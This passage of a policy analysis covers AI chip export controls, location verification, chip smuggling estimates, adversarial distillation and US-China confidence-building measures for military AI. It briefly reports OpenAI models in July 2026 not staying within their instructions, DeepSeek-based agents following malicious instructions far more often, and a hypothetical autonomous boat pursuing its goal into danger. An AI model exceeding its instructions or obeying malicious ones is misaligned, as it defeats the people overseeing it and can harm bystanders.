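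The objection is much weaker against location checks, because they only measure where a chip is. They still add software, which can contain flaws, but the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the checks, replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. Beijing has its own reasons to object, since it is the main target of the controls, but it could not rule out tampering by examining a chip. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough assurance that nobody has altered a chip during design or manufacture. Suspicion of American chips would therefore continue even if Washington required no security features.

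### Sales, privacy and tampering

Foreign customers who dislike American monitoring may buy Chinese chips instead. Supporters of monitoring answer that the realistic alternative is broad export bans, which would lose even more sales. CAIS Action Fund argues that location verification would let BIS approve more exports without losing track of the chips. This is persuasive for countries that Washington would otherwise restrict, but for countries that already buy freely, the feature is mostly an added burden and the sales argument against it is stronger.

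Privacy depends on what a chip reports. A rough location reveals little about a large data centre, which is hard to hide anyway. Reports on training data or software could expose trade secrets, so they would need the sealed environment described above.

Physical tampering is the most serious technical problem, because commercial security features are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. In a document from March 2026, Senator Cotton's office conceded that "no tool is foolproof". But imperfect protection can still deter smugglers. A smuggler who earns $10,000 on each chip would lose money if defeating the protection cost $15,000 per chip. If one flaw disabled the protection on every chip, however, the cost per chip could fall to almost nothing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout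 the chip, each of which checks for authorisation independently, to avoid such a single point of failure.

CSIS's *Trusted Chips* raises the separate concern that talk of trusted chips, a term it says still lacks a clear definition, could distract from solving policy problems. A security module can enforce the terms of a licence, but officials still have to decide who should get a licence.

### The Chip Security Act

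Congress has focused on tracking where chips are. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, was planning a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts agreed. On 15 May, he and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version.

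In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately but never in writing that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. According to CAIS Action Fund, the company has described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop", and prototypes already run on its H100 chips. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology support the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, but they may gain business from it.

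Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. That largely answers the industry's complaint, since the Commerce Department could not demand technology that did not work.

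It also allows Commerce to write a weak rule. Commerce could choose signals from the chip, inspections or company attestations, and attestations might be little more than paperwork. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, and that it permits but doesn't require Commerce to keep a register of exported chips. The lack of a required register matters more for the CNAS proposal, because verifying training would need one.

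The committee also lengthened the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Require reports of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |

After that assessment, Commerce would have up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms, but it could decide not to. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might start in December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030.

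In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, filed a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would direct the Commerce Department to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt chip security, as CNAS researchers had suggested. It also covers chips that someone has illegally "accessed", not only diverted (Huizenga 2026). By July the Senate's defence bill was expected to include the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and a final text was due in December.

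### What Nvidia is already doing

Nvidia has started to check chip locations itself. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and would help customers prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

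Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had earlier declined to say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. A smuggler's customer is unlikely to run the software, but if honest owners do, investigators can look first at the chips that have stopped reporting. However, the requirement covers only some foreign buyers, and Nvidia could withdraw it. A law could cover every exporter of such chips, including Nvidia's competitors.

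## What are chip export controls for, and how much do they leak?

CNAS authors argue for keeping the best AI chips out of China both to preserve the American lead in AI and to keep dangerous abilities among developers that governments can regulate. CNAS reports often use these reasons together because both favour stricter enforcement, but the two reasons lead to different answers about how many chips to sell and to whom.

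CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) is mostly about which country leads in AI. Chips are easier to control than know-how. The country with the most compute can train the strongest models, run more experiments and serve more users, and these advantages may reinforce one another.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more explicit about the concern over dangerous abilities. Fist and Grunewald worried about models that could help develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks unaided. Building a leading model took thousands of chips, so they wanted to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. They noted that the same checks would help keep chips from Russia and from terrorists, who are not major competitors in AI.

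The two aims conflict over sales to other countries. Filling the world's data centres with American chips before China can offer its own helps the United States stay ahead. *Global Compute and National Security* recommends partnerships with Brazil, India and the Gulf states, while keeping the most powerful systems in the United States and its closest allies. But each large data centre abroad is another place where someone could build a dangerous model. A 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates provided for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. CNAS researchers supported it on condition that it included security measures, which negotiators had not yet settled.

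A lead in AI can give a country time for safety work, if it uses the time that way, but the controls that protect the lead may make Beijing less willing to agree on rules for both countries. In April 2026 the White House accused actors, mainly Chinese ones, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) suggested that the accusation could complicate President Trump's visit to Beijing, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called it a new round of technology controls. The two presidents still discussed AI the next month, though the dispute may have made an agreement harder.

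### Four years of changing rules

The US has both tightened and loosened its chip export controls, although the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the long-term trend as one of tightening.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of chips above set performance limits, and of some chipmaking tools |
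| October 2023 | BIS redraws the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with caps on exports to most countries |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration restricts the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales after all |
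| January 2026 | BIS allows sales of the more powerful H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data with one another. Nvidia therefore made versions of its chips for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally. As CSET explains, BIS dropped connection speed from its test a year later. By then DeepSeek had bought the H800s it used to train its best-known models.

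In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders estimate how many chips the H200 decision could let China buy. The rule caps exports of each chip at half the number that American customers have bought, and the US government would take a 25 per cent fee. They estimate that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, including a similar chip from AMD. They expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 in 2026. That figure is an average of two very different forecasts, so the permitted imports could be between 1.6 and 4 times Chinese production.

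Egan and Sanders observe that American compute has been growing about threefold a year, so the US lead would still widen if exports stayed fixed. That may partly reassure people who care mainly about the lead, but it doesn't make Chinese models less capable. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, a tenth of the permitted chips could complete about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly three times the threshold in California's law on frontier models.

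The rule also requires exporters to certify that Chinese military users will not get the chips. Egan and Sanders consider this almost unenforceable, because buyers can pass the chips on, and Chinese cloud companies would have to report customers even against the Communist Party's wishes.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. iFlyTek, which is under US sanctions, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

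Under the rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H200s, which would complete roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at full speed, less than the EU's threshold for models that pose a systemic risk.

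The limit therefore allows ordinary commercial use but not training a frontier model at one site. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a developer might still spread its work across unrelated ones. BIS, the agency CNAS authors want to strengthen, did not write the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council.

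The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. BIS cited the risk of smuggling. CNAS researchers had wanted to draw some countries closer, including Brazil, by supplying them with compute, so the two aims of the controls conflicted in Brazil's case.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

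In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, restricted chips into China that year. They gave an even chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the median estimate for 2024 at about 140,000, more than eleven times the 12,500 figure, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

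The researchers base this on China's long record of evading US controls, the strong demand for American chips, press investigations and online advertisements. Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, and the researchers found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, though some were probably fake.

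In one case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

Grunewald and Fist estimated the total with a simulation that repeatedly draws values for uncertain quantities and combines them. It covers two routes:

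- **Small resellers:** between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
- **Cloud companies used as fronts:** between one and ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of them to China.

They estimated a 75 per cent chance that smugglers relied mainly on resellers, a 20 per cent chance that they used both routes and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

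Most of the smuggling estimate depends on the researchers' judgement that some resellers are much bigger than the average implied by news reports. The geometric midpoints of the reseller ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, which gives 117,000 chips a year, fairly close to the published median of 140,000. But the news reports imply an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, and at that rate 75 sellers would move just 15,000. Reported single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips support the judgement about large sellers, but the researchers admit that they paid more attention to how smuggling could succeed than to how it could fail. An estimate in the tens of thousands seems well supported, while 140,000 is a reasonable guess.

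Later evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* found that evasion was probably more common than people had suspected. The CAIS Action Fund says smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At the $50,000 a chip paid in the Malaysian case, that would be about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same rate. The Fund also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying there was "no evidence" of diversion, a position he had abandoned by December 2026.

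Smuggling was not China's main source of compute in 2024, on the median estimate. Grunewald and Fist estimate that it supplied 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent, and 6 per cent of its capacity for running models. China also got chips in two ways that catching every smuggler would not have stopped. Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million H20s to China legally in 2024, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made two to three million processor parts that ended up with Huawei, probably through a front company.

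### What would better enforcement take?

BIS spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024, while three reported smuggling cases probably earned the smugglers $140 million in profit. One American officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist make six recommendations:

- Chip companies should check buyers more thoroughly and make their distributors do the same.
- BIS should require a report whenever more than 100 restricted chips change owner or location abroad.
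- Chip designers should add location verification.
- Intelligence agencies should map smuggling networks and share what they find with BIS.
- Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf.
- Congress should raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million.

The 2023 paper had proposed a way to measure the problem as well. BIS would keep a register of exported chips and ask owners at short notice to produce a random sample. If *S* is the number of chips abroad, *N* the number of smuggled chips that BIS wants to detect and *p* the confidence it wants, then:

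inspections needed = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 out of a million chips had been smuggled to China, BIS would need 229 inspections to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If one chip in 20 were missing, 45 inspections would be enough. Repeating the 229 inspections every six months would take about 460 a year, and the whole programme would cost about $11 million, a small part of BIS's budget. BIS could then measure smuggling and rely much less on guesswork.

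### Copying the models

A developer short of chips can also distill someone else's model, which means sending it a large number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, is about foreign rivals who distill a company's models without permission, often through fake accounts.

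A Chinese company that wants its model to write better software can ask an American model for thousands of worked solutions and try to extract the reasoning behind them. It can also use the American model to remove errors from the company's training data and grade the new model's attempts. The company still needs chips for training, but American data centres do much of the heavy computation needed to produce the training material.

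Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. One outside researcher estimated the total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Remler and Hayum say that even a third of that would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as much, which is a large multiple but smaller than they claim.

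Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified to a Senate committee about the theft of American AI technology and said there was strong evidence of such copying by Chinese companies (Toner 2026). How much it helps them is less certain. Just Security notes that outsiders cannot easily measure the gain, since a proper test would mean training the same model with and without the copied material, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Remler and Hayum argue that capable companies in a fierce market would not bother copying if it did not work, which makes a benefit likely but gives little indication of its size.

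Blacklisting the middlemen may not stop them, because BIS does not treat online access to a model as an export it can control. The remote-access rule covers chips in data centres, so it does not close this gap. Remler and Hayum want AI companies to share warning signs with one another, and they want the president to use emergency powers to ban services to designated offenders. They also want to keep the chip controls, because a company needs compute to train on what it has copied and to serve the resulting model to customers.

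### Models anyone can download

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026) reports that at least seven Chinese developers now make highly capable models, most notably for coding and reasoning. In February 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5, which works with Huawei's chips and scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. Like its competitors' models that season, it came with open weights, so export controls cannot withdraw it, although they might have delayed it.

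Remler says that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026 it had published three, all weeks or months late. He also wants classified testing of Chinese models and monthly meetings with allies. These measures would show officials what a model could do, but would not stop others from using it. His argument that Western researchers have given Chinese developers "a free pass" is a good reason to test Chinese models as carefully as American ones, but not to test American models less, since a dangerous ability is just as dangerous in either country.

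### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that scarcity has pushed Chinese companies to innovate, making progress through better use of memory and artificial training data instead of the newest chips. Similarly, earlier controls failed to stop Huawei from including 5G technology in its Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023.

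Egan and Michelle Nie concede in CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) that US controls have intensified China's efforts to make its own chips. But those efforts began before the controls, with a 2015 industrial plan, they add, and China still cannot make advanced chips in large numbers. They think the worse mistake is to keep selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China, because Chinese engineers learn from them. The MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, would stop both at advanced Chinese factories and press allies to do the same. Allied governments complain that Washington asks their companies to give up Chinese sales while letting Nvidia sell the H200 there.

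Figures on computing power support CNAS's argument. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent, despite smuggling. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

The figures on models support the critics. If China has a fifth of America's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, Chinese developers should be about 19 months behind. But DeepSeek's R1 came just over four months after the OpenAI model it matched, and GLM-5 was close to American models only a few months old. This comparison is crude, because no single company uses a whole country's chips and public tests capture only some of a model's abilities. Still, it suggests that a large gap in chips produces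 a much smaller gap in published models. This could be due to more efficient methods, as Chatham House would expect, or to distillation.

Chinese commentators debated whether to accept the offer of H200 chips for faster progress or refuse it to protect domestic suppliers, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes. Customs officials reportedly blocked the chips, and the government told companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry even when American chips are available, so selling it more of them would probably not stop it from trying to build one. The 2022 controls may still have made Beijing more determined, and lifting them now would not undo that.

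The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* asks what the controls should achieve and how to measure their success. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, the controls could succeed even if China made all its own chips, as long as American chips stayed better and more plentiful. Chinese self-sufficiency would be a much greater loss if the aim is to keep dangerous AI capabilities subject to rules, because American registers, inspections and licences would no longer cover the chips on which Chinese developers trained their models. Washington would then need Beijing's agreement to any limits on how those chips were used.

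## Could rival militaries agree on rules to prevent AI accidents?

Rivals who refuse to limit their weapons may still agree on ways to avoid fighting by accident. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre look for such agreements on military AI, offering their proposals as ideas to study rather than firm recommendations. The most developed proposal, a set of rules for encounters with autonomous vehicles, copies a 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. Recent diplomacy between the United States and China has also raised the much harder subject of limiting AI development that neither side can observe from outside.

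### How could AI start a fight that nobody ordered?

A naval officer will understand an order to defend a country's territorial claims without starting a war. An autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer fit the situation, and its commanders cannot foresee every case. A drone might cross a border to get a better view, for example, without malfunctioning. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. The best language models now can, though the behavior of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed that they do not reliably stay within their instructions.

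Militaries want autonomous vehicles partly because the vehicles can keep working without a radio link. But without a link, nobody can call them back, so they might go on fighting after political leaders had agreed a ceasefire. Something similar happened in the War of 1812, when two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly.

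The other side also has to guess what an autonomous vehicle's behaviour means. If the vehicle opens fire, its target cannot easily tell whether the cause was an order or a programming mistake. A human crew's actions can raise the same doubt, but someone can ask the crew what they were told to do. By 2021, drones had already been involved in incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. None of those incidents started a war, so the case for new rules rests more on reasoning than on experience.

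### What could states promise each other?

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or a code of conduct, that lowers the chance of war by accident or misreading. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Most confidence-building measures require much less than arms control, under which states give up weapons or ways of using them.

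| Measure | What states would do | What others could see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public norms | Publish principles for military AI | Whether conduct matches them | Hypocrisy weakens the norm |
| Academic dialogues | Let outside experts meet | The meetings | They commit nobody |
| Military-to-military talks | Explain systems and deployments in private | Whether the systems behave as described | Hardest when trust is lowest |
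| Code of conduct | Agree written principles | Depends on how specific they are | Exposes the honest side if the other cheats |
| Public support for testing | Stress its importance and fund it | Speeches and spending | Practice may differ in private |
| Openness about testing | Publish procedures, not technical details | The procedures, but not whether anyone follows them | Rivals learn to field better weapons |
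| Common testing standards | Agree what counts as a good test | Very little | The same |
| Shared civilian safety research | Fund joint projects | The projects and their results | The same |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Follow rules when forces meet | How the vehicles behave | States may gain by breaking the rules |
| Marking | Show a vehicle's autonomy with paint, lights or radio signals | The marking, but not the software | Others may misread it, or it may be false |
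| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of agreed zones | Any vehicle inside a zone | May look like giving up a territorial claim |

Two further measures would keep humans in control of nuclear launches and ban uncrewed submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons.

Helping a rival test its weapons properly would lead to fewer accidents in peacetime, but it would also make those weapons work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing general testing procedures and withholding the technical details. This reduces the risk of strengthening the rival, but it probably also does less to prevent accidents.

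Confidence-building measures have a mixed record outside the Cold War. India and China had several for their disputed border, but their soldiers still clashed there in 2020. Both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and this probably limited deaths. In cyberspace, the major powers could not even agree on basic definitions.

### What did the 1972 agreement do?

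In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening moves. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Among other things, it required them to:

- take steps to avoid collisions;
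- stay out of each other's formations;
- avoid manoeuvres in areas of heavy sea traffic;
- keep surveillance ships at a safe distance from whatever they were watching.

It also banned simulated attacks and set up regular consultations. Inspectors did not have to board ships, because each captain could see whether the other was obeying the rules.

The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs handled the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention.

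The agreement is well regarded, although nobody can say how many clashes it prevented, since both navies had other reasons to be careful. It did not end confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The agreement dealt with conduct on the high seas, and this dispute was about whether the Americans could be there at all.

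Many encounters between the United States and China are of that second kind. The two countries signed maritime accords in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft continued to have incidents. These accords are a closer but less encouraging precedent for an agreement on AI than the Soviet one. Still, in February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

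Horowitz and Scharre propose a modern version that would set rules for autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. Outsiders can observe how a vehicle behaves even though they cannot inspect its code.

The best rules are those a state would hurt itself by breaking. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Other rules fail under pressure. Before the First World War, the law on capturing ships was written for warships that could safely stop a merchant ship and look after its crew. A submarine had to surface to do this, which exposed it to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. An autonomous incidents agreement would probably fail in the same way once a war had begun, so it would mainly be useful in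 peacetime and crises.

### One encounter at sea

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat is assigned to identify every ship in a disputed strait. After losing its radio link, it heads for a rival's destroyer at 30 knots because its software has learned that getting close is the surest way to identify a ship.

**Without an agreement**, the destroyer's captain does not know whether the boat is taking photographs, carrying explosives or malfunctioning. Nobody on board can answer the radio. The boat is two kilometres away and will arrive in just over two minutes. The captain opens fire. If the boat's owner has announced that its vessels will shoot back when attacked, a second boat nearby may now fire back. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that such a "shoot-second" policy could be stable if every country adopted it. That is true as long as nobody fires first by mistake, but here the policy turns one mistake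 into an exchange of fire.

**With an agreement**, uncrewed boats must stay two kilometres away from warships, broadcast that they are autonomous and turn away when they receive a standard signal. The captain already knows that boats of this type are in the strait. He sends the signal at five kilometres, which leaves the boat more than three minutes to turn before it breaks the distance rule. The encounter ends if the boat turns. Otherwise, the captain can use the hotline, and the boat's owner may confirm a fault and agree that he should disable it.

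The rules mainly reduce how often a captain has to decide whether to fire. They do not give him more time in the last two kilometres. If one of 1,000 such approaches is a real attack and captains, unable to tell which, fire on 5 per cent of the harmless boats, they destroy about 50 by mistake. If the rules make 99 per cent of the harmless boats turn away, about ten keep coming along with the attacker. Even if captains fire on all of them, they destroy about ten harmless boats instead of 50.

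But under the agreement, one in 11 boats that ignore the signal is an attacker, compared with one in 1,000 without it, so a captain has more reason to fire on such a boat. A faulty boat is therefore in more danger, which is why the hotline matters. An enemy could also program a boat to obey the rules until the last moment.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The broadest agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023. It resembles the code of conduct in the table. States that endorse it accept that they should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command and minimise unintended bias and accidents. They should also take appropriate measures throughout a system's life, according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of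 Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

Vergun reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted the first full meeting. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

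China and Russia were missing from the Declaration's early list of endorsers. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that they may have objected more to the United States having written the document than to its content. Israel and Ukraine, which were both using AI in war, were also missing. The Declaration may still encourage good practice among the states that endorsed it, but it does nothing directly about the encounters that worried Horowitz and Scharre most, those between the United States and its main rivals. Because it is not legally binding, a government could stop following it without formally withdrawing, which makes its influence today hard to judge from the number of endorsements.

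### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced nothing concrete, and the Chinese side used the meeting partly to protest American technology restrictions. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The next attempt began at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Just before it, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that new talks could go better than the earlier failed ones. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

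When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the AI measures don't restrain either country and include no verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures, like those of the Cold War.

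On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were friendly, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

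On 17 November, two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also depends on each side promptly recognising its own incidents, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

Naval officers negotiated the 1972 agreement quietly, whereas Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A quarrel over tariffs or chips could hold up work on AI accidents. The planned military memorandum is more like the 1972 agreement and might be a better place for rules on autonomous vehicles.

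### "Verification, not trust"

Some people in the AI industry want governments to go much further. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Pacing means deliberately slowing model improvement. In September, leaders of the top companies called for urgent, coordinated pacing. A CNAS commentary, *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust*, predicted that the coming summit between Trump and Xi would probably disappoint them.

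How much verification an agreement needs depends on what it covers. A captain can see whether another boat keeps its distance, but nobody outside a company can see whether the company has slowed its research. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that two countries can manage without trusting each other if they agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also holding back.

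The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) objects that the methods of arms control do not suit AI. Inspectors can count missiles and check them against a limit, but AI is a general-purpose capability. This is a good objection to counting models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker one to counting the inputs used to make them. NIPP itself describes the competition as one over inputs such as compute and chip factories, and chips are physical objects that could have some of the verification built in.

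AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler method, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. If inspectors instead visited each site at random about once a month, a forbidden training run lasting 90 days would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding every visit. With about one visit a year, the chance would be 78 per cent. Both figures assume that inspectors would recognise the run and that they know about every site. Finding every site may be the harder problem.

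Inspectors would also learn secrets. According to War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness that proves a state is complying can also expose things it needs to hide. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read OpenAI's messages soon. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for scientists from both countries to develop checks that do not reveal model weights or trade secrets. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the question together, as in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

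Even good technology would not remove China's distrust of arms control. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* links this distrust to a belief that such negotiations helped weaken the Soviet Union. China has also never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came only nine months before the first US-Soviet agreements of this kind. Both make an early deal on pacing unlikely, but they are less of an obstacle to rules for encounters at sea, which would not limit China's AI and would resemble rules China has signed before.

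Critics also worry that Beijing would use talks to gain time. NIPP argues that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it caught up. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a country might leave an agreement after its partners had held back, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, or stay in and cheat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, instead expects China to refuse a pacing deal because it would be stuck in second place.

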